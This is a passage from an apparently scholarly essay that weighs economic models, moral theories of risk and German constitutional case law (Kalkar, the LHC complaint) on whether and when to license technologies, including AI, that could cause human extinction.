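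Their method discounts future welfare, in this case by 3 percent a year, so welfare 196 years away counts for only about 0.3 percent of its full value. With γ at 1.5, the planner will therefore accept an AI that is certain to end humanity, provided it does so at least 196 years after taking over. The lawyer would find this unacceptable, because a duty that humanity continue to exist would forbid it, however rich the AI made people in the meantime.

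### Whether refusal leaves humanity safe

Both of these economic models compare a world with risky AI to one with no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that existing technology already poses some risk, and that growth can help reduce it. In their main model, more advanced technology raises the yearly risk of catastrophe, but a society can lower the risk by giving up some of the consumption its technology makes possible. A poor society gives up little because it needs the consumption, but a richer one spends more on safety, as in Aschenbrenner's earlier argument. The yearly risk therefore rises and then falls.

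In the simulation, γ is 1.5 and the risk today is 0.1 percent a year. The risk starts to fall around the middle of this century, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. If progress stopped today and the risk stayed at 0.1 percent, humanity would have only about a 37 percent chance of lasting another thousand years, and catastrophe would come eventually. An immediate ten-year advance would raise the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points. The risk in this model comes directly from technology, which also resolves Thorstad's objection that it came from consumption in the earlier version.

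This result helps the applicant less than it seems to, because it concerns faster progress in all technologies together. A regulator who refuses one dangerous machine does not stop progress in vaccines or disease detection. The model also relies on rich societies giving up some wealth for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they might do this partly by banning risky methods of production, so refusing a licence could be one of the choices that reduce the risk.

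Trammell and Aschenbrenner also distinguish the risk of introducing a new technology from the risk of living with it. If each new technology carries a fixed risk when people first try it, trying it sooner doesn't change the total risk, but never trying it avoids that risk. Jones's one-off risk and the applicant's are both of this kind. The newest version of their work, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is usually above zero. That is a good argument against halting technology altogether, but a regulator still has to judge each machine individually.

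### Who gains and who loses

A technology can raise average life expectancy while lowering it for some people. Suppose a machine would add 20 years to everyone's life but has a 30 percent chance of killing everyone. Someone with 40 years left gains two expected years, because 0.7 × 60 = 42. A sick person with ten years left gains eleven, and a child with 70 years left loses seven. The average change is positive only because other people's gains offset the child's loss.

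With Bostrom's life expectancy of 1,400 years, the child also gains at any risk below 95 percent, so people disagree mainly about how long to wait. Bostrom says that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. If a government gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice require, it should wait less. Jones finds that poor people have more reason than rich people to gamble for higher living standards. This is a serious challenge to the lawyer, because refusing may suit healthy people in rich countries but leave others without their only hope of treatment.

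But the models assume that poor people would receive the benefits. Everyone bears the risk of extinction, while companies and governments decide who gets the medicine. An applicant who cites benefits to poor people should have to show how the medicine will reach them.

Adding up expected years can also hide who dies. Bostrom notes that *x* can stand for either the chance that everyone dies or the expected share of the population killed. On the second reading, a machine certain to kill 96 people in every 100 and give the rest 1,400 years would pass his first test, since 0.04 × 1,400 is 56 years, more than the present 40. The people it killed could reasonably reject it. If nobody knew in advance who would die, a defender could say that each person had been given a good bet, but people are usually entitled to refuse even a good bet.

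### Consent to a risk that nobody can avoid

The surgery in Bostrom's comparison requires the patient's consent. Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and calls the omission elitist. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to consent would amount to a ban, which he suggests might go too far. But he says builders of superintelligence should, at the very least, have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

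A majority vote only partly solves the problem of consent. If consent matters because each person's life is their own to risk, a majority can't consent for everyone else, just as two patients can't consent for a third. A vote might be enough if consent matters because decisions that affect everyone should be made in public and by fair rules. But a majority could then approve a very large risk, and older voters could outvote young people, who have more years to lose.

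People allow governments to impose some risks without asking each person. Traffic, for example, kills pedestrians who never agreed to it. But pedestrians also benefit from ambulances and deliveries, the risk to each of them is small, and a court can make a careless driver compensate a victim's family. A catastrophic technology endangers even people who don't want what it offers, and if it causes extinction, nobody will be left to compensate or to change the rule that allowed it. These differences justify a much stricter standard than the one for traffic, but they don't show that a single objector should always be able to stop a project.

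Consent would also change whose attitude to risk counts. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the decision. They think these people's careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk, and that competition may push them to go ahead anyway. The planner in the models is supposed to act for everyone, but a real decision could reflect the preferences of the people most willing to take that risk.

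Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe to live to a thousand. He cites no survey, and a dying person might answer differently from a healthy one. A defender of the calculation could say that people who refuse misunderstand their own interests. Häggström calls this paternalism and says he could not favour it when it would carry a high chance of killing everyone. Doctors may not operate on competent adults who refuse, even when the operation would probably save them, and a government that overrode the whole world's refusal would need a better reason than a longer life expectancy.

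### What people value besides their own years

Bostrom considers people's concern for one another but expects its effects roughly to cancel out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. Häggström points out that this covers only people now alive. Someone who cares about later generations has a reason for caution that the needs of elderly relatives cannot cancel in the same way. Scheffler's infertility example suggests that many people have such a reason.

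Some arithmetic shows how strong this concern would have to be. Suppose people value humanity's survival after their deaths as much as *s* extra years of their own lives. Launching is then worthwhile if

(1 − *x*) × (1,400 + *s*) > 40 + *s*

If *s* is 40, the limit falls only from 97 to 94 percent. To bring it down to 10 percent, people would have to value humanity's survival as much as 12,200 years of their own lives. If the machine raises life expectancy only to 60, a value of 140 years is enough. So moderate concern for posterity can outweigh a small gain in life expectancy, but not an offer of 1,400 years. People who would still refuse that offer probably don't see humanity's survival as something to trade for years of life, just as many parents would not give up a child for any number of extra years.

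Counting future people's interests doesn't always favour caution, because they would enjoy the benefits too. In one of Jones's examples, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles everyone's lifespan. This doubles the total number of years lived, so a planner who counts all those years equally will accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent. In another example, AI halves the death rate and brings unlimited wealth, and the planner hardly discounts the future. The acceptable risk is then about 91 percent, even when γ is 3.

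Counting future people makes a greater difference to the timing. Suppose humanity could last a million years, and waiting a century would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The wait would save 10,000 years of human history on average and delay the benefits by only 100. Most people alive today would be dead by then, which is why the best waits in Bostrom's models are much shorter. His maxipok rule, which puts avoiding existential catastrophe first, would support waiting the century. An expected-welfare regulator must therefore decide how much future people count before choosing a launch date.

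### The deaths that a refusal allows

The lawyer can reject all these bargains by appealing to Jonas's ban on wagering humanity. Bostrom replies that refusing is also deadly. In response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he argues that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, since disease, ageing and other tragedies kill about 170,000 people a day.

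His sentence is true of each person now alive but not of humanity. Without superintelligence, people will die at different times over the next century, and others will replace them. If the launch goes wrong, everyone dies together and no later generations are born. On a strict person-affecting view, this difference doesn't matter in itself, so the surgery comparison works. On Jonas's view, the difference is decisive. His exception for a humanity already facing extinction would not apply, because ordinary mortality threatens individuals and not the species.

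The lawyer still has to justify the delay to the people who will die during it. A one-in-a-thousand risk to eight billion people is 8 million expected deaths. If the machine could immediately end the deaths that Bostrom counts, a delay of 47 days would also lead to 8 million deaths. No machine could do this at once, since treatments take time to test and distribute, but within a few years even a partial success would save more people than the risk would be expected to kill. Someone who refuses the licence has to accept the deaths it would have prevented as a foreseeable result.

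The lawyer can answer that disease kills these people, not the regulator, and that someone who needs rescue is not usually entitled to have other people's lives put in danger to provide it. Likewise, the surgeon may not kill one patient to save five. But the surgeon's victim faces certain death and gains nothing, whereas the people at risk from the machine might also be cured by it. The regulator's case is closer to that of Knutsson's driver, who is hurrying an injured passenger to hospital. The passenger's need justifies a small extra danger to pedestrians, but not a one-in-three chance of killing everyone on the street.

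If so, the benefits to dying people can count in favour of a licence even under a duty not to endanger humanity, as long as the risk is low enough. If the regulator refuses, people who lose the chance of a cure have a claim to serious public spending on safer ways of finding one, and to a new decision when researchers have made the machine safer. The regulator can reverse a refusal that proves too cautious, but that won't help those who died in the meantime.

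## How such a duty applies to small risks and to risks on both sides

If the duty not to endanger humanity allows a low enough risk, the lawyer has to say how low. Someone who gives the duty lexical priority will want to allow no risk at all, since no amount of any other good could outweigh extinction. But almost everything people do changes the chance of extinction slightly. A university that teaches microbiology may train someone who later designs a plague, but if it closes the course, it may fail to train the person who would have stopped one.

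### When no risk is small enough

Suppose a rule forbids a certain kind of act whatever good it would do, and someone is considering an act that might be of that kind. Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that all three ways of applying the rule fail. The rule could forbid every act that has any chance of breaking it, which would rule out nearly everything. It could forbid only acts that are certain to break it, which would rule out almost nothing, because people are hardly ever certain. Or it could forbid only acts whose chance of breaking it is above a threshold, such as 1 percent.

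Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, calls the trouble with zero tolerance for risk the Paralysis Problem. It most directly affects the duty not to endanger. A regulator who tolerated no risk would have to refuse the applicant's machine and every vaccine laboratory, since a pathogen might escape from one. But the regulator also couldn't close existing laboratories if closing them made the next plague harder to stop.

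People can always follow the duty to preserve, because at least one of the available options has the lowest risk of extinction. But the duty leaves no room for other aims. Huemer gives a parallel from the arts. If one new masterpiece were worth more than any number of small improvements to poor people's lives, donors would have to give everything to art schools as long as one more student had some chance of producing one. Likewise, a government that gave lexical priority to survival would have to spend its hospital budget on telescopes if another telescope cut the risk from asteroids by one in a trillion. A defender can reply that a society needs hospitals and schools to go on preventing disasters. That would justify funding many services, but not hospices, because their patients won't help prevent disasters.

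Giving up lexical priority also has a drawback. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, points out that anyone who maximises expected utility and would like the world's income to rise by 0.1 percent must accept a small enough chance of human extinction to get it. Stefánsson notes that this may be hard to accept, but that people risk their lives crossing the road to pick up a $10 bill. The comparison makes tiny risks seem less outrageous, although the person crossing the road risks only their own life.

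### Risks that pass one at a time

A threshold seems a sensible compromise only when someone takes a single risk. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagined two skiers on different slopes, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A sniper can save each group only by shooting that group's skier. The sniper believes it is permissible to kill someone who is attacking others on purpose, but absolutely wrong to kill someone who doesn't realise the danger.

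Suppose the sniper may shoot when the chance that a skier is innocent is below 10 percent, and that for each skier, independently, the chance is 6 percent. The sniper may then shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − 0.94² = 0.116

or nearly 12 percent, so the sniper may not shoot both. One could say that each shot should be judged separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with a sniper who can hit both skiers with a single bullet. That shot would be over the limit, yet it is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters.

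A licensing authority would face the same problem. If it refuses any machine with more than a 0.1 percent risk of extinction, it can still license a hundred machines at 0.09 percent each, for a total risk of about 8.6 percent. An applicant could also divide a dangerous project into stages and apply for each one separately. Stefánsson similarly argues that a regulator who ignores the trivial risk from each chemical may overlook a serious risk from all of them together.

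One reply, by the philosophers Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch, is to apply the threshold to each possible victim instead of each act. The sniper may then shoot both skiers, because neither faces more than a 6 percent chance of being wrongly killed. Huemer shows that this has strange results in war. Suppose a soldier could end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being a civilian, or by destroying one of ten cities, picked at random by a computer, and killing its million inhabitants. If the limit is 10 percent per person, the soldier must choose the city. The reply also doesn't help with extinction. Every project endangers the same eight billion people, so the risks to each of them add up just as the risks to humanity do.

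The authority could instead add up all the risks it has allowed and judge each new licence against the total. Huemer objects to this method in the case of criminal trials. If there were a fixed limit on the total chance of convicting an innocent person, each conviction would use up part of it, and later juries would need ever stronger evidence until they could convict nobody. The objection is much weaker for extinction. A country can make many wrongful convictions, each a separate wrong, and still improve its courts, but extinction can happen only once, so people have reason to limit the total chance that it ever does. A world authority could set that limit at, for example, 1 percent per century and count the risk from every licence towards it. But someone would have to track the total for all countries, and the first to build dangerous machines might use up the whole limit before others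 applied to build more useful ones.

Lee-Stronach proves more generally that no absolute rule can judge each act by its own riskiness alone, allow some risks while forbidding others, and give the same verdict whether people describe the acts singly or as a group. Lee-Stronach thinks that other absolute theories survive. One possibility is a rule that compares the available options and forbids those that don't minimize wrongdoing. Applied to extinction, such a rule would come close to the duty to preserve, and the hospice would again lose its budget.

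Huemer's own solution is to deny that any reason has infinite weight. If a violation that is certain to occur has weight *W*, one with probability *p* has weight *p* × *W*, and enough good can outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stricter version that caps how much the good can count. Suppose the benefits of all new technology can total at most 1 point, and causing extinction counts for −1,000. Then no benefit can justify a total risk above 0.1 percent. A risk of 0.05 percent counts for −0.5, so a machine that carries it must bring benefits of at least half a point. Dividing a project into stages doesn't make it easier to justify, because the regulator counts the risks and benefits of all the stages together.

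This is probably the best form for a duty not to endanger, but it is no longer absolute in the way the lawyer hoped. The cap is also odd, since saving a life doesn't seem to matter less because doctors have already saved many others. Someone has to choose the numbers too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what principle could favour 0.1 percent over 0.2 or 0.01. Laws often draw arbitrary lines, such as speed limits, and an arbitrary line is easier to defend when everyone can see that there has to be one somewhere. German law avoids a number by using the test of whether harm is practically excluded.

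### Planning for the worst outcome

All these repairs need a probability, and for some technologies nobody has a reliable one. The maximin rule, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, needs only a ranking of the outcomes. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein 2024) quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. With one option you either get $100 or get shot, and with the other you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the chances, the second seems wiser.

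As a general rule, maximin is far too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option worth either 7 or 6 with one worth either 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, because its worst outcome is better by one, even though the second may turn out more than twice as good. Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions, most of which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls:

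- people have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- they care little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options have outcomes that nobody could accept;
- the threats are realistic.

The applicant's machine doesn't meet these conditions, because people dying of cancer care a great deal about a cure, so the condition about gains fails. Sunstein makes the same point about AI, where removing the worst case would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and money. He adds that when the condition does hold, the rule is almost trivial, since anyone would give up a dollar to avoid a possible catastrophe without needing a principle. Gardiner therefore makes maximin plausible by excluding the cases where a duty would have to override large benefits.

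The rule also requires a cautious option that guarantees an acceptable outcome, and a ban may not do that. If humanity could die out with or without the machine, both options have the same worst outcome, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. If the regulator also counts Pettigrew's long and miserable future as possible, extinction isn't the worst outcome, and maximin would favour a peaceful extinction over risking that future.

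*The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum 2014) discusses a real technology that carries grave risks whether or not it is used. Aircraft or balloons could cool the planet by releasing particles into the upper atmosphere, but the particles fall out within about five to ten years, so people would have to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic stopped the work, temperatures would rise rapidly just when survivors were least able to cope, and Baum thinks this double catastrophe could end humanity. Without the particles, some warming scenarios would at times make much of the Earth's land too hot and humid for people to survive outdoors. A regulator who considers only the worst case on each side learns very little about what to do.

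Minimax regret takes lost benefits into account. Under this rule, people compare each outcome with the best they could have had in the same circumstances, then choose the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. Suppose, as before, that survival is worth 10,000 units, the machine's benefits add 100, and extinction is worth nothing. If people build the machine and it fails, they lose 10,000 units. If they ban it and a plague comes that it would have stopped, they lose 10,100. Minimax regret therefore favors building, even if the failure is a thousand times more likely than the plague. When both options can end in extinction, the choice under a rule that ignores probabilities will depend on some minor difference.

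The precautionary principle holds that uncertainty about a harm is no reason to put off preventing it. In its strong form, it requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment. Sunstein argues in *Paralyzing Principle* that there are risks on every side, so the principle forbids every step, including doing nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that most versions cover only severe harms, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. This is a good answer for asbestos, which governments allowed for too long because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease. It is less useful when both acting and not acting could lead to extinction, because the regulator then has to compare the two risks.

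Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, recommends precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible, for three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Politicians may put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later. And sometimes nobody can assign probabilities. The first two reasons correct common mistakes in weighing welfare, so an economist can accept them without believing in a duty to preserve humanity. In his later article, Sunstein says that much should depend on how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes, and on what people lose by avoiding it. That makes the principle usable, but a large enough benefit can override it, so the applicant could return with a proposal that offers larger benefits.

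*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) holds that the better reason to give bad outcomes extra weight is that worse outcomes deserve more attention, even when their probabilities are known. This view would support caution about the applicant's machine, whose risk is known to be one in a thousand. But it still weighs outcomes against each other, so a big enough gain can outweigh a small enough risk.

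### Which threats are realistic

Hopster observes that everyone working on the precautionary principle seems to agree that it covers only realistic possibilities. Excluding fanciful dangers before applying the principle removes much of the paralysis, because nobody has to cancel a microbiology course for fear that it will anger a demon. But it doesn't help with the vaccine laboratory, because opening it and closing it both carry realistic dangers.

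It is also hard to say what makes a threat realistic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik requires scientific arguments that the threat is plausible, such as precedents, analogies or a good fit with what scientists already know. He distinguishes plausibility from probability, so a plausible threat may have almost no chance of happening. Baum describes a case that would test this standard. In 1974 astronomers at Arecibo in Puerto Rico sent a radio message towards a cluster of stars 25,000 light years away. Nobody knows whether anyone will receive it, or whether the recipients would be friendly. Scientists have never found life beyond Earth, but nothing they know rules it out, so Resnik's criteria could support either accepting the threat as realistic or dismissing it.

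If a threat can be plausible but nearly impossible, the plausibility test lets in remote dangers that could be grounds for stopping almost anything. If the regulator also excludes threats that are too unlikely, the test is partly a probability threshold, and small risks below it can again add up. Sunstein notices this puzzle in Gardiner's condition, since someone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already judged its probability. The test also doesn't protect against dangers that science hasn't yet described. Before the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938, it would probably have excluded the threat of a single bomb that could destroy a city.

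### Tiny chances in the economist's sum

Expected welfare also has trouble with remote dangers, because it multiplies their small probabilities by losses that may be enormous. In many economic models, welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Scientists have too little data to rule out extreme warming, so the probability of ever worse outcomes may shrink quite slowly. In a 2009 result he called the "dismal theorem", Weitzman showed that the expected loss from climate change can then be infinite, and that people should be willing to pay almost anything to insure against it.

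A simple sum shows how this happens. Suppose there is a 1 in 2 chance of losing 2 units, a 1 in 4 chance of losing 4, a 1 in 8 chance of losing 8, and so on for ever. The expected loss is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which has no limit. If the chances were 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on, the expected loss would be only a quarter of a unit. The answer depends on how fast the probabilities of the very worst outcomes fall, and those are the ones that people have the least evidence about.

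The theorem holds only if losses can grow without limit. Stefánsson reports that the philosopher John Broome doubts they can, because we are a finite species on a finite planet. For people now alive, extinction is a terrible but finite loss. An economist who counts only their interests can cap the loss at $3.3 quadrillion for Americans, at $10 million a life, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction is an expected loss of only $3,300. An economist who counts everyone who might ever live can't cap the loss this way, because there may be no obvious limit to their number.

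Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it implies that, for any sure benefit and any probability, however tiny, that probability of a good enough outcome is better than the sure benefit. Under such a theory, an inventor could claim the whole health budget for a device with a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of saving a large enough future. The theory would also imply that we should accept any sure loss to avoid an equally tiny chance of a bad enough outcome.

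Economists have two usual responses to this problem. They could ignore tiny probabilities, but then a long series of ignored risks can add up to a near certainty, as with the licences. They could instead limit how good or bad an outcome can be rated, but this can make people reckless in desperate situations. When things are already close to the worst possible rating, further losses hardly change it, so almost any gamble looks worth taking.

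There is also a good argument for accepting some fanaticism. Suppose a doctor can either cure one patient out of a million, chosen by lottery, or take a one-in-a-million chance of curing all of them and giving each a slightly longer life. Each patient has the same chance of a cure either way but would live longer if cured under the second option, so every patient should prefer it, even though it will almost certainly cure nobody. The same reasoning applies to a billion or a trillion patients with proportionally smaller chances, so anyone who rejects such gambles below some probability must sometimes refuse the option that is better for every patient.

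Neither side has a fully satisfactory solution, because fanatical theories have a problem too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that these theories recommend gambles that are better than any of their possible results. If the losses in the sum above were prizes instead, a ticket for the lottery would have infinite expected value. Any prize is finite, so the winner should always be willing to exchange it for another ticket.

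However, fanaticism is a bigger problem for a duty with lexical priority than for the economist's sum. The sum leads to fanaticism only if the possible loss is unlimited, and the loss to people now alive is limited. Lexical priority leads to fanaticism even when the loss is finite.

### A ban and a machine compared over ten decades

Suppose that if the regulator bans a machine, humanity faces a 0.2 percent chance of extinction in each of the next ten decades from other causes. If the applicant builds the machine, there is a single 0.5 percent chance that it destroys humanity at the start. If it doesn't, it halves the other risks to 0.1 percent per decade. Over the century, the chance of extinction with a ban is

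1 − 0.998¹⁰ = 2.0 percent

and with the machine it is

1 − 0.995 × 0.999¹⁰ = 1.5 percent.

| Rule | Verdict on the machine |
|---|---|
| Duty to preserve | Build it, because total risk is lower |
| Duty not to endanger, no tolerance | Ban it |
| Duty not to endanger, limit of 0.1 percent on created risk | Ban it |
| Duty not to endanger, limit of 1 percent on created risk | Building is allowed but not required |
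| Expected welfare | Depends on the benefits and on whose welfare counts |

The two limits give different results only because they are set at different numbers. Under the 1 percent limit, the regulator may consider other matters, such as the machine's benefits and whether people consent to it. If the regulator judged each machine separately, this limit would also allow a second and a third with the same risk, although the three together would create a risk of about 1.5 percent. If the 1 percent limit applied to the total risk, the regulator could allow only two.

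The applicant might ask the regulator to subtract the risk the machine removes from the risk it creates. A regulator who agreed would be applying the duty to preserve, and the machine would pass any limit, because over the century it removes about twice as much risk as it creates. The duty not to endanger treats the two risks differently, for the same reason that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five. Jonas's exception for a humanity already in danger might still permit the machine, if a 2 percent risk over a century is grave enough and no safer remedy would work.

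The duty to preserve is harder to apply than the totals suggest, because the answer depends on how far ahead a regulator looks. The machine's risk comes at once, while its protection lowers risk by only 0.1 percentage points per decade, so it takes five decades to make up for the initial danger. A regulator who looks thirty years ahead should ban it, and one who looks a hundred years ahead should license it. The answer also depends on the accuracy of the estimates. If the initial risk were 1 percent instead of 0.5, the two totals would be almost equal, and experts on new technologies often disagree by much more than a factor of two.

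The economist needs more than these numbers to reach a verdict. Leaving aside any other benefits, someone with 40 years left to live would lose about 44 days of life expectancy if the applicant built the machine, because the danger comes early and much of the protection comes too late to help. Anyone with less than about a century to live would lose something. So an economist who counts only people now alive would want a ban, unless the machine also brought benefits worth more than those lost days, as a cure for a common cancer easily could.

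Later generations gain from the machine, but how much depends on whether its protection continues after the tenth decade. At a risk of 0.2 percent per decade, humanity would last about 5,000 more years on average. Building the machine would add about 25 years to that figure if its protection ended after a century, and nearly 5,000 if the protection lasted forever. The economist would also need to know how good those years were likely to be, and how much weight to give them against the lives of people today.

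The regulator may also do better to delay building the machine than to build it now or never. Each decade of delay leaves humanity without the machine's protection, which adds about 0.1 percentage points of risk. Under the duty to preserve, waiting is worthwhile as long as another decade of research lowers the machine's own risk by more than that. If research halves the machine's risk every decade, from 0.5 percent to 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, the duty to preserve favours building after two decades, for a total risk of 1.32 percent over the century. The duty not to endanger, with a limit of 0.1 percent, allows building after three decades, for a total of 1.35 percent, so two regulators who disagreed about building the machine today would differ by only ten years.

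## What German constitutional law requires of technologies that might cause catastrophe

Since the 1970s, German judges have limited the risks of technology without setting a numerical threshold such as 0.1 percent. They base the limit on the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which gives every person a right to life and physical integrity. This right plainly bars the state from killing people, but judges also read it as requiring the state to protect people's lives from dangers that others create. Someone who lives near a dangerous plant can therefore challenge the government's decision to allow it, and the courts must decide how much danger that person has to accept.

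### The reactor at Kalkar

In December 1972 the authorities issued a first construction permit for a nuclear power station at Kalkar, in North Rhine-Westphalia, with a fast breeder reactor, which makes plutonium as it runs. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to overturn the permit. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a permit only if the operator took every precaution necessary in the light of existing science and technology. The state's higher administrative court thought that parliament should have set more specific rules for a technology with such grave consequences, and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

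In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act. The court held that nuclear power affects citizens' freedom and living conditions so deeply that only parliament may decide whether to permit it. Parliament had done so by passing the Act, and it bears the political responsibility for the consequences. The executive assesses each plant, because it is better equipped to keep adjusting safety measures as knowledge grows. Nobody could yet say whether breeder reactors would be useful or harmful, and the judges declined to replace the politicians' forecast with their own because the law contains no criteria for making one.

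However, the constitution may oblige parliament to reconsider its choice if unexpected developments cast doubt on it. Where people can reasonably doubt whether a danger will materialise, every branch of the state must make every effort to recognise that danger in time. Kalkar was only a prototype, and parliament was not due to decide on large-scale use until the 1990s at the earliest, so it didn't yet have to settle questions such as what to do with the waste.

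The court also defended the Act's vague wording. If a statute refers to "generally recognized technical rules", officials need only find out what most practising engineers think, but those rules lag behind new technology. The Act refers instead to existing scientific knowledge, so officials must keep up with research. The judges thought that rigid limits in the statute would make people less safe because they would soon be out of date. Precautions that were good enough for an applicant's last licence may therefore not be good enough for the next.

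### Danger, risk and residual risk

The court held that the authorities may license a plant even if nobody can rule out future damage with absolute certainty, so the farmer could not demand a reactor with no risk of failure. But the probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and the worse the possible harm, the lower it must be. Marburger (1981) finds the same idea in Germany's general law on public safety, where "danger" covers both how likely a harm is and how large it would be. In exceptional cases, even a remote possibility of harm can count as a danger.

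Under the court's sliding scale, a harm ten times as bad might be tolerable only if it were a tenth as likely, which resembles an economist's multiplication of harm by probability. But the court's rule does not include the economist's next step, which is to compare the expected harm with the reactor's benefits.

German lawyers usually sort hazards into three levels. A danger is a harm likely enough, given its size, that the state must avert it. A risk is a less likely harm that still requires precautions. Residual risk is what remains once harm is practically excluded, and citizens must tolerate it. The lines between them are not sharp, and Marburger complains that writers on nuclear law use too many different terms for the levels. The administrative court in Freiburg had gone further and called for absolute safety, which no reactor can offer.

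### A complaint about the end of the world

The Large Hadron Collider is a particle accelerator in a 27-kilometre tunnel near Geneva. CERN, which runs it, had twenty member states in 2008, including Germany. One theory of gravity implied that the collisions might create microscopic black holes, and Otto Rössler, a professor at Tübingen, warned that these could swallow the Earth. In *Der LHC ist sicher* (2008), the chairman of the committee KET replied on behalf of German particle physicists that this was out of the question.

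The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) summarised the physicists' reasons for considering the collider safe. The collider might not produce black holes at all. If it did, they should evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking's theory predicts. If Hawking was wrong and they were stable, they would still be harmless, because cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere. If such black holes could destroy planets and stars, the dense stars known as white dwarfs and neutron stars could not exist.

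A German woman who lived in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, was not convinced. She thought the planet had less than five years left in the worst case. She asked the courts to make Germany press CERN to limit the collider's energy to a level older machines had already used, at least until someone had refuted the warning empirically. An administrative court in Cologne rejected her request, and so did the higher administrative court that had once referred the Kalkar case.

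On 18 February 2010 a chamber of the Constitutional Court declined to admit her complaint. A chamber is a panel of three judges that decides cases that raise no new constitutional question, and these judges thought that Kalkar and a second nuclear case had already settled the principles. Their reasoning therefore carries less authority than a judgment by one of the court's two senates. Even so, they didn't require her to wait for the end of the main proceedings in the lower courts, because the collider would probably reach the energy she feared before then, and if her fears were correct she would lose her rights permanently.

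### What the state must be able to rule out

The test is in paragraphs 12 to 16 of the order. The judges accepted that a threat to life that rests only on theory may, exceptionally, count as an infringement of the right to life. The greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state has to act. An outcome of "apocalyptic" proportions must be practically excluded as a possible result of a scientific project, judged by the current state of science and technology.

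They then explained that the state must take suitable precautions if scientists are discussing an intelligible way in which a catastrophe could happen, or if experts can't completely rule one out. If the state itself is taking part in the activity that creates the risk, it must refrain from doing so.

By contrast, the judges classed as residual risk any hypothetical chains of events too speculative to raise reasonable doubt, because human knowledge is limited and nobody can exclude future harm with absolute certainty. In a society that relies on science and technology, all citizens must bear this uncertainty. The state may even fund research that involves it, since large experiments at the edge of knowledge can always produce surprises. In return, officials must exhaust the available sources of knowledge and carry out an expert analysis of the risk.

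Finally, the judges said a complainant must explain coherently that a danger exists and that the state has either done nothing about it or taken plainly useless measures. She can't just point to isolated warnings or demand that the government disprove every warning discussed in public. Without this requirement, officials could not tell warnings they must investigate from what the judges called irrelevant hypothetical prophecies.

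The requirement of practical exclusion seems to put the burden of proof on the builder, while the requirement of a coherent account puts it on the objector. The two are compatible if they apply in order. The objector must first describe how the disaster could happen, at a level that experts can engage with, and only then must the state be able to say that the disaster is practically excluded. The more defensible reading of Jonas's heuristics of fear follows the same order.

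### Why she lost

The complaint failed at the first of these steps. The judges said that general distrust of the laws of physics cannot establish a danger. They said a reasonable doubt must address the counterarguments and, in an advanced science, meet an adequate technical standard. The complainant's case relied partly on ideas such as an "atto-quasar", which by her own account no one had published or worked out even in outline. She also attacked Hawking's theory, although the safety case did not depend on it. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), a press report, quoted the court's conclusion that she could not give "a coherent account of how her fears would come about".

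The judges rejected the complainant's argument that the size of the harm should make up for the weakness of the evidence. A larger harm obliges the state to act on a smaller probability, but someone still has to show at least a conceivable link between the experiment and the harm. In the nuclear cases, nobody doubted that a reactor contains deadly radioactivity, and the only question was whether engineers could control it, whereas at CERN the existence of the danger was itself in dispute. If complainants never had to offer anything that others could check, anyone could stop any research project by inventing a disaster specific to it.

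The judges also refused to decide which physicists were right. The government has to consider every defensible scientific view, but it doesn't have to follow each one. Weighing them is the government's job, and a court only checks whether it has done so. In the papers before the court, even the minority of scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, while the majority thought the minority's assumptions impossible. The government could rely on the majority. The judges admitted that even well-tested knowledge is only the latest error that nobody has yet refuted, but thought the state could not be expected to wait for anything better.

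This deference is reasonable in most disputes about technology, but less so here, because Germany was a member of CERN and the government was assessing a project it helped to run. The complainant had objected that officials adopted the majority's view without examining it. The chamber ruled that this objection did not show a breach of constitutional law. The requirement of practical exclusion gives little protection if officials can meet their duty to investigate by repeating what the builders' colleagues say.

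### The American case

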